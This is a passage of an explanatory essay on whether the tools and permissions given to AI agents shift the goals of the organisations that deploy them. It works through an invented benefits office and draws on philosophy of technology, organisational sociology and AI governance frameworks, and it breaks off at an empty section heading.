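# Do the affordances of AI agents push deployers toward particular goals, whatever they intend?

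## Agents, deployers and goals: what the question asks

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with software tools, that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on its surroundings. An organisation that deploys one has to decide what it can read, change, send, buy or measure, and often bases that decision on cost, security and convenience. If it equips the agent for some kinds of work and not others, it may come to care more about the work the agent can do, even though nobody there set out to change the organisation's aims. The question is whether this happens, and to which organisations.

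People doubted that tools were neutral long before AI. In the philosophy of technology, an affordance is what a thing makes possible, easier or harder for a particular user in particular circumstances.

The goals in question are those of the organisation that deploys the agent. The difficulty, if there is one, can arise even when the agent follows every instruction correctly, so it differs from the familiar worry that an AI agent will do something its owners do not want.

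### What an agent can reach, and who decides

Unlike a chatbot that gives a single answer, an agent works in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, explain that the system plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome and repeats the process. An agent handling a claim for housing support might look up the claimant's income, find that a tenancy agreement is missing, write to ask for it and read the reply before moving to a decision. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" to describe a pattern of output, without implying understanding or intent. Under *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, a system must in practice have write access to a computer and be able to choose its tools to count as an agent.

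The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides its tools, permissions and tasks. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the word in nearly the same way. It covers any individual or organisation, public or private, that has authority over the AI system it uses, but leaves out people who use one privately rather than for work. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name.

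An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions allow it to take. A tool is software that the model can call, such as a database query, an email client or a payment service. A permission is the authorisation to use a tool in a given way, so an agent may have a tool that opens a claims database but permission only to read it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes action space from autonomy, which is the degree to which the agent decides how to reach a goal. An agent that must ask a human before every step can still have a wide action space. Action space matters more for this question, because even a fully autonomous agent cannot act outside it.

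Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use "affordances" to mean an AI system's own opportunities to affect the world. This report is about what an agent with those opportunities makes easy or hard for its deployer.

The IMDA framework includes the case of Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. To decide how much the agent could do alone, Dayos scored every type of ticket before launch by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets, access requests and status inquiries, which make up 60% of all tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security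 changes and production deployments.

These sensible tests measure the harm of work done badly but not what is lost when work goes undone. A deployer that uses only such tests has no reason to expect the limits on what its agent can do to match what the deployer considers important.

### A benefits office

This report uses an invented example throughout. A public office pays a benefit to people on low incomes. Its official goals are to decide incoming claims and to reach eligible people who have never claimed. The office adopts an agent that can read claims, answer claimants and close cases. The agent cannot do outreach because it works from case files, and people who have never claimed have no file, so the omission is not due to indifference. Finding these people requires giving talks at clinics, spending afternoons at food banks and working patiently with community groups.

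Suppose a claim used to take a caseworker an hour and an outreach visit an afternoon. With the agent, a claim takes a few minutes of a supervisor's time, while a visit still takes an afternoon. The agent also keeps a log, so the office now has a daily count of closed claims but no count of the people it failed to reach.

Two years later, the office closes claims twice as fast, and its outreach team has shrunk from ten people to three. The wording of its published aims is the same, but have its goals changed?

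### Official and operative goals

The answer depends on whether "goals" means official or operative goals, a distinction the sociologist Charles Perrow drew in 1961. An organisation's official goals are what it says it is for and would endorse on reflection. Its operative goals are "the ends sought through the actual operating policies of the organization", in words the quotation site Quotewise attributes to Perrow. They show in what the organisation measures, rewards and puts effort into.

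Kerr (1975), in an essay on reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, quotes Perrow's remark that official goals are "purposely vague and general". In Kerr's example, hardly anyone objects to the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care, but agreement shrinks once somebody specifies where the money will come from, a detail that belongs to operative goals. Similarly, the benefits office's official goals don't set how many decided claims are worth one newly reached family. Budgets, targets and promotions settle that in practice. Because this trade-off can change a lot while the official goals stay the same, a mission statement is poor evidence of whether goals have changed.

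Goals also come in levels. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. In the example the office is the entity, and the agent is part of the system, along with the caseworkers and the post room. They then arrange goals in a hierarchy in which lower goals serve higher ones:

- At the top are ideals. For the office, that nobody who qualifies goes without support.
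- Strategic goals come next and are long-term and rather loosely defined, such as deciding claims fairly and raising the share of eligible people who claim.
- Tactical goals support them: clear the backlog by spring, set up a partnership with the city's clinics.
- Operational goals are the day's work, such as closing two hundred claims or visiting the food bank on Thursday.

Changes at different levels of the hierarchy have very different effects. If the office replaces paper letters with the agent's messages, an operational goal has changed but the goals above it have not. If the office still closes two hundred claims a day but no longer treats that as a way to get support to people who need it, the link between the daily target and its purpose is broken. Chin and colleagues add that an entity can contain smaller entities with their own goals. A team leader's targets may therefore change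 well before the ministry's strategy does, or without the strategy ever changing.

Some revision of goals is healthy, so a troubling case has to involve more than revision. Chin and colleagues hold that an entity in control must be able to set and re-set its goals, that those goals should be plausibly attainable, and that they can change with the entity's own capacities. A new tool changes what is attainable, and an office that revised none of its goals after its costs fell so sharply would be badly run.

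### Three readings of the thesis

The claim that tools push deployers toward particular goals can mean several things, and some of the disagreement about it is probably between people who have different versions in mind. For example, two offices might adopt the same agent with different intents, meaning the goals they held beforehand. The northern office has always put the backlog first and gives outreach 20% of the weight in its targets and budget, while the southern office gives outreach 60%.

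On the weak reading, tools change what some deployers do. This is true if the southern office cuts its visits, even if the northern office carries on as before. One clear case is enough to establish the weak reading, and few people would dispute it.

The middle reading is that tools move operative goals in the same direction among deployers with different intents. Outreach might fall to 10% in the north and 45% in the south. The two offices would still differ in ways that reflect their intents, but both would have moved toward what the agent can do. Because this is a claim about a tendency, one office that resisted would not refute it, but many would.

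On the strong reading, tools determine their deployers' goals, whatever the deployers intend. Both offices end at around 5%, and what either wanted at the start no longer helps to predict anything. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, sorted theories of organisations partly by whether they make deterministic or voluntaristic assumptions about human nature, and the strong reading is at the deterministic extreme. A single office that adopts the agent, keeps it and still values outreach as much as before would refute the strong reading.

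### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the case for the thesis runs like this:

1. Tools make some actions likelier. The office closes more claims once closing a claim is cheap.
2. People adjust their ends to the means they have. Managers who see closed claims every morning begin to treat them as what the office is for.
3. The adjustment is more than a sensible reallocation of effort, and it lasts. Reallocation means moving effort toward what has become cheaper while valuing the same things as before. The managers have gone further and now value outreach less, and they would continue to do so if the agent went away.
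4. This happens to deployers whose intentions differ. It happens in the south, where outreach came first, as well as in the north.

The weak reading needs little more than the claim that tools make some actions more likely, while the middle reading needs all four premises. The strong reading does not follow even from all four, because deployers with different intentions can all shift their goals and still end up with different ones.

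### Three rival explanations

Suppose a survey finds that offices with claims agents put more weight on closing claims than offices without them. We would expect this result if the thesis were true, but also in at least three situations where no tool has changed anybody's goals.

The simplest explanation is that deployers chose tools that suited goals they already had. An office worried about its backlog, for example, looked for a tool to shorten it. A less obvious explanation is that offices devoted to outreach tried the agent, found it little use and dropped it, so a survey of current users would miss them. This is a form of natural selection, which Astley and Van de Ven count among their four basic views of organisations. It can produce a group of users with similar goals even if no office has changed its own. Records of what each office wanted before it bought an agent would help test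 these explanations, provided they also cover the offices that gave up.

A single incentive can also lead a deployer to choose both the tool and the goal. A company that lives on advertising revenue has a reason to buy software that holds people's attention and to make attention its target. It would keep that target without the software. For the benefits office, the incentive might come from a finance ministry that penalises slow decisions. Comparing offices that use the same agent under different funding rules would show how much funding affects their goals. But the ministry may have started to penalise slow decisions only after the agents' logs made speed easy to count. In that case the agents influenced the goal partly through the incentive, and controlling for the incentive would understate their effect.

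An office may also reallocate effort without changing its goals, and from outside this is very hard to distinguish from a real change of goals. If it values both its aims exactly as before, it may well do more of whatever has become easier, or it may do the reverse and send its freed caseworkers out to the food banks. Effort is one of the signs by which people recognise an operative goal, so a shift in effort looks like a shift in goals even when the office is only using its staff sensibly. Two other signs are more telling: how many decided claims the managers would give up to reach one more family, and what the office does when the easier task becomes hard again.

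### Evidence that would separate them

The best evidence would come from giving the same tool at random to deployers with different intents. For example, researchers could record the targets and budgets of sixty benefits offices, and how each office trades off claims against outreach. They would then give the claims agent to thirty of the offices by lottery. If the two groups later differed systematically, earlier preferences could not explain the difference, because the offices did not choose whether to get the agent. Nor could existing pressure from the ministry, which affects both groups alike.

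If outreach then became a lower priority in the offices with the agent, both those that were keen on it at the start and those that were not, the middle reading would gain real support. If it became a lower priority only in offices that were lukewarm about it from the start, the result would support little more than the weak reading. The strong reading would require the thirty offices to converge on the same level of priority for outreach, regardless of where they began.

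A lottery does not rule out reallocation, because costs fall for the winning offices and they may only be responding to that. The trial therefore needs a second stage, in which the researchers withdraw the agent, or make outreach just as cheap, and observe whether the offices change their targets. Offices that were only responding to costs should restore their old targets, while those whose goals had changed would keep measuring and rewarding closed claims. Targets are a better guide than headcount here, because an office that has dismissed its outreach staff may be slow to rebuild the team only because hiring is expensive.

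A further group of offices could receive an agent that does outreach and cannot touch claims. If the actions available to an agent influence an office's goals, these offices should shift toward outreach instead. If they too became preoccupied with whatever the agent's log counts, the counting would be a more likely cause than the available actions.

Few organisations will let anyone run such a lottery, so most of the evidence has to come from rougher substitutes. When a head office imposes one tool on its branches, it removes much of their choice over the tool, but it usually imposes its own targets at the same time. A staggered roll-out allows comparison before and after adoption, and between early and late branches, but only if somebody recorded the goals beforehand. Laboratory experiments can assign tools at random fairly easily, but they study individuals working for an hour or so, while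 an organisation's budget may take years to change.

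## What an affordance is, and whether tools are neutral between goals

The first premise is that tools make some actions more likely. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether tools favour anything at all, and many of them now use the word "affordance", which has at least three meanings.

### From frozen lakes to software agents

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment makes possible for a particular animal. His best-known account of it is in a 1979 book on visual perception. Koutamanis (2025), in *The Case for Design Affordances*, gives the example of a frozen lake, which affords walking to a wolf but not to an elephant. The ice is the same in both cases, so the affordance must be a relation between the ice and the animal. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, points out that Gibson's affordances exist whether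 or not anyone knows about them. The ice would afford walking to the wolf even if the wolf never noticed the lake.

Some of Gibson's successors treat an affordance as a disposition of the environment, and others as a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. The choice hardly matters for a benefits office, because on every version what a tool affords depends on the user as well as the tool. Koutamanis's review makes the more useful point that affordances come in degrees. A walker can pass under a low branch by stooping and under a lower one by crawling, which takes more effort. The office could close claims before it had an agent, so a yes-or-no notion of affordance would not capture what the agent changed.

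Donald Norman introduced the word "affordance" to design in 1988, in a book about how people work out how to use unfamiliar doors and taps. Eleven years later he complained that designers were misusing it, and took some of the blame. He had been writing about perceived affordances, the actions a user believes are possible. A user can click anywhere on a screen, and an icon only shows where a click will do something useful. Real and perceived affordances can therefore differ. The benefits agent might be able to list the streets where few people claim, without any manager knowing it. Or a button marked "contact resident" might lead managers to think, wrongly, that the agent can write to people who have no file.

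In AI safety the user is the AI system itself. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, define a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment gives it. They use the idea to separate three kinds of capability:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any imaginable set of affordances.
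- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web lacks this contextual capability if it has no internet connection.
- Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after getting hold of further affordances. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find an online calculator.

Stix and colleagues take their definition of affordances from this framework.

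An agent's abilities can change without changing what its deployer can do, and vice versa. Suppose the office gives an agent read-only access to its claims records and asks for a daily chart of claims closed per caseworker. The agent can change almost nothing, so a safety auditor would find little to worry about, but managers can now compare their staff every morning for the first time. If the office instead gave the agent a payment tool and never used it, the auditor would have more to worry about, but the managers would notice no difference. An organisation needs a list of an agent's tools to restrict them for safety, but that list is a poor guide to how the agent has changed its deployer's options.

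### Six ways a tool can push

Davis and Chouinard (2016), in *Theorizing Affordances*, object to the idea that an artefact either affords an action or does not. They name six mechanisms: artefacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse and allow. An artefact allows an action when it permits the action without favouring it. The verbs are shorthand for a design's effect on its users and do not imply that software has intentions. A post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, illustrates the first two with an online sign-up form that requests an answer in every blank but demands one only in those marked with a red star.

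Each mechanism could correspond to some feature of the benefits agent:

| Mechanism | Feature of the agent | Effect on the office |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A dashboard lists the claims that await approval and prompts the supervisor to clear them | Supervisors can ignore the prompt, but it is the first thing they see each day |
| Demand | Every task needs a case number | Staff who want the agent's help must present their work as a case |
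| Encourage | The review form opens with "close case" already selected | Closing a case takes one click, and keeping it open takes several |
| Discourage | Staff must enter outreach visits by hand, over four screens | Some visits go unrecorded |
| Refuse | The agent has no tool for contacting people without a file | Nobody can hand outreach over to the agent |
| Allow | A notes field accepts any text | A caseworker can note that a claimant's neighbour may also qualify, but nothing happens as a result |

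Most of these features are easy to change; somebody could rewrite the review form in an afternoon. The case number requirement is probably the most important of the six, although it looks like bookkeeping, because it stops anyone from creating a task for a person who has never made a claim. Very likely nobody at the office ever discussed it as policy.

How strongly a feature pushes depends on who is using it. Davis and Chouinard name three conditions, which Davis explained to Laddapong in *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*. Perception is what someone knows about a technology's functions. Dexterity is their skill and capacity to operate it. Cultural and institutional legitimacy is how much social support they have for using it.

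Suppose the southern office, which puts outreach first, has an analyst who knows that the claims records can show where few people claim. The analyst can write the query, and the director considers this a good use of their time. There, the agent makes outreach easier. The northern office has the same software but no analyst, so nobody there searches the records for these areas. This matters for the fourth premise, that the adjustment happens to deployers whose intentions differ. Offices with different intentions will often have different staff and rules, so the same agent may not push them in the same direction.

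Koutamanis criticises "dexterity" as a vague substitute for an older term, "effectivities", which means a particular animal's capacities for action at a given moment. The criticism has some merit when the user is an organisation. The office's capacity for outreach comes from ten people and the clinics that know them. If the team shrinks to three, outreach becomes harder even though the software hasn't changed.

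Legitimacy causes a different problem. If institutional support helps determine what an agent affords, then so do a ministry's penalties for slow decisions. Those penalties would no longer count as an outside incentive, so the first section's rival explanation, that an outside incentive produced both the tool and the goal, would be ruled out by definition. Anyone testing the thesis should therefore record the ministry's penalties separately from the agent's design.

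### Features, capabilities, incentives and nudges

A feature is a property of the tool alone. The agent's log is a feature, but it lets managers compare caseworkers only if somebody reads it. Davis (2023) describes affordances as how features "shape, but do not determine" a technology's functions and effects.

A capability belongs to the system that acts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) includes a philosophical definition under which a machine-learning system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something it "tried" to do. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, use the word more narrowly, for actions that an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. They prefer to analyse actions rather than tools because the two do not match one to one. Several competing products let an agent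 search the web, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets it both submit code and read other people's proposed changes. The model inside the benefits agent may be able to write an excellent invitation to a talk at a clinic, but the office gains little from that skill when the agent has no way to send the invitation to people who have no file.

An incentive is a reward or penalty for acting. The ministry can introduce a fine for late decisions without changing the agent, and the office can buy the agent while the fines stay the same. Incentives and affordances overlap if "incentive" includes the money, time and effort that acting takes, as it usually does in economics. This overlap matters for the last of the four terms.

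Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the word "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*, define it as a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, gives the example of UK workplace pensions, which moved from opt-in to opt-out enrolment. He reports a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers. The review form that opens with "close case" already selected is also a nudge, because a supervisor can easily change the selection.

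The agent as a whole does much more than nudge. Suppose a claim that used to take an hour now takes four minutes, and a visit takes a four-hour afternoon. The office used to give up four closed claims to make a visit, and now it gives up sixty. That is a large change in economic incentives, and it would remain even if the office reset every default and hid the dashboard.

This makes the first premise easier to defend and the third harder to defend. A fifteenfold fall in cost will almost certainly change what an office does, but the change may only be reallocation. If a default changed behaviour, that would be harder to explain as a sensible response to costs, because the costs would have barely changed.

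### The case for neutrality

The best-known defence of neutral tools is the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. The philosopher Joseph Pitt turned it into an explicit argument in 2014. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs it like this:

1. If an artefact embodies values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefact.
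2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defends the second premise by discussing Langdon Winner's famous example of a bridge that a planner built low to keep buses, and so poor black passengers, away from the beach. Pitt asks his critics to find the racism in the engineering drawings. They could point to the bridge's height, but that is only one of many figures in the drawings. In the finished bridge, Pitt sees only "bricks and stones and pavement". People also attach different values to the same object. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to its players.

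Engineers who choose between a safer and a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling have to weigh safety against money, so the ceiling reflects their values. Pitt accepts this but considers it trivial, because he says every human decision reflects values in the same way, so we learn nothing about technology in particular.

Miller rejects both premises. He argues against the first that values in artefacts are often effective because people don't notice them. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only a bench. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also thinks Pitt is wrong but does not accept this argument. Most people could not tell from the code of Twitter, now X, whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a competent programmer could. Miller's examples show only that values can be hard to identify, not that they are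 unidentifiable. Heyndels is right, so the dispute depends on the second premise.

Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He also points to design documents that state the designers' values, and to signs that express a concern for safety. Heyndels thinks a defender of neutrality can dismiss these examples, because a sign's meaning may come entirely from the people who read it.

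Heyndels's own reply is that Pitt describes artefacts as if they were only lumps of matter. An artefact also has a function, which is why there can be a bad hammer. Researchers routinely identify functions. Historians search archives to find out what a planner wanted a bridge to do, and sociologists can show that a totem pole helps hold a group together even if no member intends that. If a designer gave an artefact a morally good or bad function, and people mostly use it that way, researchers can identify a value from that function. Heyndels extends this argument to harmful functions that nobody intended. One of his examples, taken from Miller, is a camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's.

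Like the camera, the benefits agent would have an unintended function, since nobody meant it to draw effort away from outreach. But researchers would first have to show that it does draw effort away. We can therefore use Heyndels's argument to classify the effect if it exists, but not as evidence that it exists.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. Attitudes to disability have changed since the builders of the New York subway filled it with stairs, but making the whole system accessible now would be practically impossible. Software can last too. In 2016 the US nuclear arsenal still depended on computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks. An agent's prompt is much easier to replace than a subway station, but the office's case numbers may be harder to replace than the prompt once the payment and audit systems depend on them.

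### Making actions likelier

Miller and Heyndels look for values in an artefact partly by asking what its designers intended. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, thinks this makes the values too hard to know and doesn't allow them to change after the design is finished. He starts from affordances instead. Artefacts make certain actions more likely, depending on the circumstances. Since people have reason to value some of these effects, Klenk concludes that artefacts embody values.

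The argument starts with a descriptive claim, that artefacts make some actions more likely, which an experiment could test. It then draws an evaluative conclusion, that artefacts therefore embody values, which is a claim about how to describe and judge them. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

Tollon accepts Klenk's approach but adds that affordances differ in force, from inviting to demanding. An assault rifle and a small handgun both make it possible to kill, but he thinks the rifle invites killing more strongly because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible. Force also varies with the user's concerns. A glass of water always affords drinking, but it attracts people only when they are thirsty.

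Two accounts in Miller show how much the user matters. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, found the power intoxicating and knew he would eventually pull the trigger if he kept carrying it. Miller uses the contrast to argue that personal experience is a weak basis for general claims about technology. Similarly, the changes an AI agent made in one office are a weak basis for claims about its effect on offices in general.

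Tollon gives no scale for measuring the "force" of an affordance. If the only sign of a strong affordance is that many people act on it, then saying they acted because it was strong explains nothing. At least for AI agents, researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the time and money an action takes before they look at how often people choose it.

### A knife, a speed bump and a browser agent

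A kitchen knife is the easiest case for Pitt. People use the same sharp edge to peel oranges and to commit murder. The knife fails Miller's test, because its edge has many ordinary justifications. Still, someone with a knife is more likely to cut things than someone without one. The knife is therefore roughly neutral between the goals that cutting serves, but not between cutting and sewing.

A speed bump is a much harder case for Pitt. Its function is safety, it needs a raised shape to do this, and there is no other obvious reason to put a hump across a road. It therefore passes Miller's test, and Heyndels lists speed bumps among the standard examples of artefacts that seem to embody moral values. Pitt could reply that he sees only asphalt, but the bump still makes drivers brake. They may brake only to protect their suspension, and be no more concerned than before about children crossing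 the road. So an artefact can embody a value and make people act in line with it even if they don't come to share it.

A general-purpose browser agent seems at first to resemble the knife. It works through the ordinary screen, moving the mouse, clicking and typing on the user's behalf, which Khoo and colleagues call "computer use". It can book a train, compare suppliers or fill in a benefits claim. None of these is its special purpose, and by Miller's test it probably embodies no particular value. Its action space is also hard to list in advance, because each website may offer more tools, as the online calculator did for the model that could not add.

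Yet even this browser agent favours some work over other work. It helps with tasks people can do through a web page, which include little of what someone does during an afternoon at a food bank. This is easy to overlook because a tool that can do almost anything on a computer can seem able to do almost anything. Which work the agent favours also depends on circumstances. If the city's community groups took bookings for talks online, it could arrange a month of visits in minutes, which might make outreach more likely.

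### What the first premise needs

None of this requires artefacts to contain values. For at least some action, the premise needs only the following to hold:

P(action | tool, goals, circumstances) > P(action | no tool, same goals, same circumstances)

A deployer with the tool is more likely to take the action than the same deployer, with the same goals, would be without it. The comparison must hold goals fixed, because otherwise the first premise would already contain the second, that people adjust their goals to the means they have. The tool is non-neutral between goals only if it also raises the likelihood more for actions that serve one goal than for actions that serve another.

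Pitt could accept all of this. According to Miller, Pitt insists that machines don't make people do anything and that people who choose to use a machine can't blame it for what they did. But someone can be fully responsible for an action that a tool made more likely. Miller objects that technology sometimes does make people do things, as when a wall forces pedestrians to go round it, but the premise doesn't depend on that objection.

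The premise is about as safe as a claim about behaviour can be when an agent cuts the cost of an action fifteenfold, provided that people know about the agent, can use it and have their institution's support. But we can't infer from it whether outreach falls or rises as a result.

A tool can make an action more likely without making people value it more. Tollon says that microwave ovens, by making it easy to heat a frozen meal for one, led people to value eating alone more than they otherwise could have. He may be right, but he gives no evidence about what the diners valued, and people who liked company as much as ever might still have eaten alone more often once it took less effort. Miller gives a better example. In the early years of the modern Olympics, judges decided sprint races by eye, but soon after photo-finish cameras became available, the sport came to require them. The cameras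 changed the standard for judging a race properly, as well as what judges were likely to do. Similarly, if a benefits office can decide a claim in a day, claimants and ministers may soon regard a week as a failure.

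## How ends come to be adjusted to the available means

When an action takes less money or effort, it can become more common even if people's goals stay the same. The second premise is that people also adjust their ends to the means they have. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), called this reverse adaptation: "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". Other writers have described similar changes under other names, and they disagree about what changes and whether the change is bad.

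### The ordinary picture of tool use

Winner contrasts reverse adaptation with the way people usually imagine using a tool. In that picture, someone starts with an end in mind, picks a tool after weighing a few alternatives, uses it in the established way, and judges the result by the original end. The benefits office would fit this picture if it set out to reach more eligible families, looked for whatever would help most, and then counted how many families it had reached.

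Winner thinks people in large technical systems rarely choose a purpose first and then the means to achieve it, because few of them take part in the whole process from purpose to result. Consumers come in at the last step, to enjoy products that other people conceived and designed. Employees often come in at the middle, where the parts of the system have to work together, and Winner finds reverse adaptation, the adjustment of ends to the available means, at this stage. An office that buys a ready-made claims agent is in a similar position to Winner's consumers, because it had no say in what the agent is for.

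He doesn't think machines steer themselves. In his comparison, a driver is still at the wheel, but the relationship between driver and car is not always what we expect.

### From efficiency to measurement

The simplest part of Winner's account is that standards spread from work to the rest of life. It makes sense to run a factory for the most output per unit of input. People who work by that standard all day, he argues, start to apply it to leisure, learning and conversation. His example is speed reading, which treats a book as information to take in as fast as possible. Nietzsche advised readers to go for a walk and think about what they had read, which would slow them down.

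Winner describes a psychological and an institutional reason that such standards stay in place. Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, thought modern society trained the problem-solving and measuring side of the personality until it dominated playfulness and feeling. The institutional reason is the way institutions set up decisions. If a form has a field only for minutes per claim, a caseworker who doubts that faster is better has no place to record that doubt.

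Broad ends also become narrower. Winner draws this point from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who used "technique" for efficient methods of every kind, from machinery to management. Ellul argued that just as their means become highly effective, people stop discussing ends such as liberty and happiness, assume they already know what they want, and concentrate on how to get it. They then come to define a vague end by the technique that serves it, so the desire to move about becomes the desire for a car, and the need to communicate becomes the need for a telephone service. At the benefits office, "nobody who qualifies goes without support" might become "every claim gets a fast and correct decision", which leaves out people who qualify but never claim.

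Some cases like this don't involve a change of ends, and Winner doesn't separate them from those that do. Someone may want a car only to get around, and may happily sell it when a good train line opens. If they kept the car and started to plan journeys as an excuse to drive it, that would be better evidence of a new end.

Any measurement technique captures some qualities and misses others. In Winner's example, American college entrance tests could measure only what students could show by marking squares on a computer-scored sheet. Many students spent much of their last school year preparing for them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing if the tests did not require it. This is Winner's best evidence, because it links a particular measure to a particular loss. But colleges used the scores, so even teachers who still cared about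 writing had a good reason to drill students in multiple choice. The example therefore can't show whether teachers' values changed or they were responding to an incentive.

Ellul's conclusion was more extreme. Once efficiency is the only standard, he wrote, a person choosing between techniques is merely "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same job. This is close to the strong reading of the thesis, that tools determine goals whatever anyone intends. Winner agrees with much of Ellul's argument, but he accepts that markets also influence which technologies people develop, and that "heroic efforts" might keep the standards of technical work out of the rest of life.

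### New missions for old capabilities

Winner then argues that because a large technical system depends on suppliers, customers and governments, its managers plan years ahead and try to control whatever could upset the plan. That includes any outside body that can change the system's goals, so managers may try to influence the goals too, for instance by lobbying regulators, advertising, or publicising a shortage that only they can fix.

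The pattern most relevant to AI agents is one Winner describes in organisations that have achieved their original purpose. They look for a new "mission" to match what they can already do, whereas in the ordinary picture society would retire the tool or find it another job. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, a new aircraft system, expeditions to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, and colonies in space. According to Winner, the basic argument each time was that the country should not break up this team of people, techniques and equipment. He suggests that such proposals win support, regardless of their value to society, when society considers the organisation important and the organisation needs the new purpose to survive.

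The agent might clear the benefits office's backlog by March. If the managers then had it re-examine ten years of closed cases just because it could, while eligible families still didn't know the benefit existed, the office would be following NASA's example.

NASA is a good example of a capability that came before its purpose, but a weaker example of people coming to value something new. Many of its engineers had probably wanted to go to Mars all along, and others wanted to keep their jobs. Winner points out that Los Angeles, Seattle and Houston needed their aircraft companies. If NASA's operative goal was always to keep NASA going, only its official goals changed.

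Winner grants that all technologies have a purpose in their original design and that the ordinary sequence may also occur. He doesn't claim that his patterns are universal or that reverse adaptation is inherently wrong. He mentions a possible test, working out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits each picture, but doesn't carry it out. His book therefore shows how ends could come to follow means but doesn't estimate how often they do.

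### Solutions that look for problems

NASA was huge and its survival was in doubt, but a capability can come before its purpose in much more ordinary circumstances. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Cohen, March and Olsen studied what they called organised anarchies, such as universities, where preferences are unclear, people don't fully understand their own methods, and participants come and go. In these organisations, problems and solutions arise separately, and somebody attaches one to the other when a decision comes up. Some solutions are "looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Peter Levine's *In defense of institutions as "garbage cans"* gives the example of a professor who consistently argues for a new faculty position. The professor could offer it as the answer to falling enrolment one year and to weak research the next.

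A manager who has just bought a claims agent could behave in the same way. But the model is also a problem for the second premise, because an organisation can't adjust ends it never had. Suppose the southern office gives outreach 60% of its weight only because that figure came out of the last budget round, and nobody there would defend it. A fall to 45% would then be hard to describe as a change in what the office wanted, although the families it fails to reach would lose just as much as if the goal had been firm. Anyone who records a deployer's goals before an agent is adopted should therefore also record how firmly people hold them, since tools may well have the most influence where goals are vaguest.

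The philosopher Abraham Kaplan explained why a solution people already have can look like the right one. His law of the instrument, which the blog post *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011) reproduces, is that a boy with a hammer will find that everything he meets needs pounding. Kaplan was thinking of scientists, who tend to frame problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. For example, when asked to select trainee pilots, one psychologist will hold long interviews, another will use projective tests, and a third will analyze questionnaires statistically.

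Kaplan's psychologists all want good pilots, and their skills affect how they understand the problem without changing that end. In the benefits office, a manager who knows the agent well may think that people don't claim because decisions take too long, while an outreach worker thinks they have never heard of the benefit. A survey of people who haven't claimed could show who is right. Evidence can correct a misunderstanding of the problem more easily than it can change what somebody cares about, so it matters whether an agent has caused a misunderstanding or changed what people care about.

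### Loyalty to the rules

In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton describes the displacement of goals, in which something people valued as a means becomes an end in itself. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it encourages more devotion to the rules than it strictly needs, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. Officials then transfer their loyalty from the organisation's aims to the rules themselves, and apply the rules even in cases nobody foresaw when writing them.

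Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau decided that the expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship to a base on territory the United States claimed.

Promotion by seniority and a secure pension reinforce this loyalty by rewarding people who stick to the rules. Pride in one's craft also reinforces it, and Merton thinks this pride often matters more than self-interest. He notes that even pickpockets delight in a difficult theft despite the risk.

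If Merton is right, displacement is more than reallocation in response to cost, because an official who has become attached to a procedure would probably defend it even after a cheaper one came along. But Merton was writing about people who spent years following rules, and an AI agent may follow the rules for them. We can't tell from his argument whether caseworkers who no longer apply the regulations by hand would become less attached to them, or would become attached to the daily count of closed claims instead.

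### Grapes out of reach

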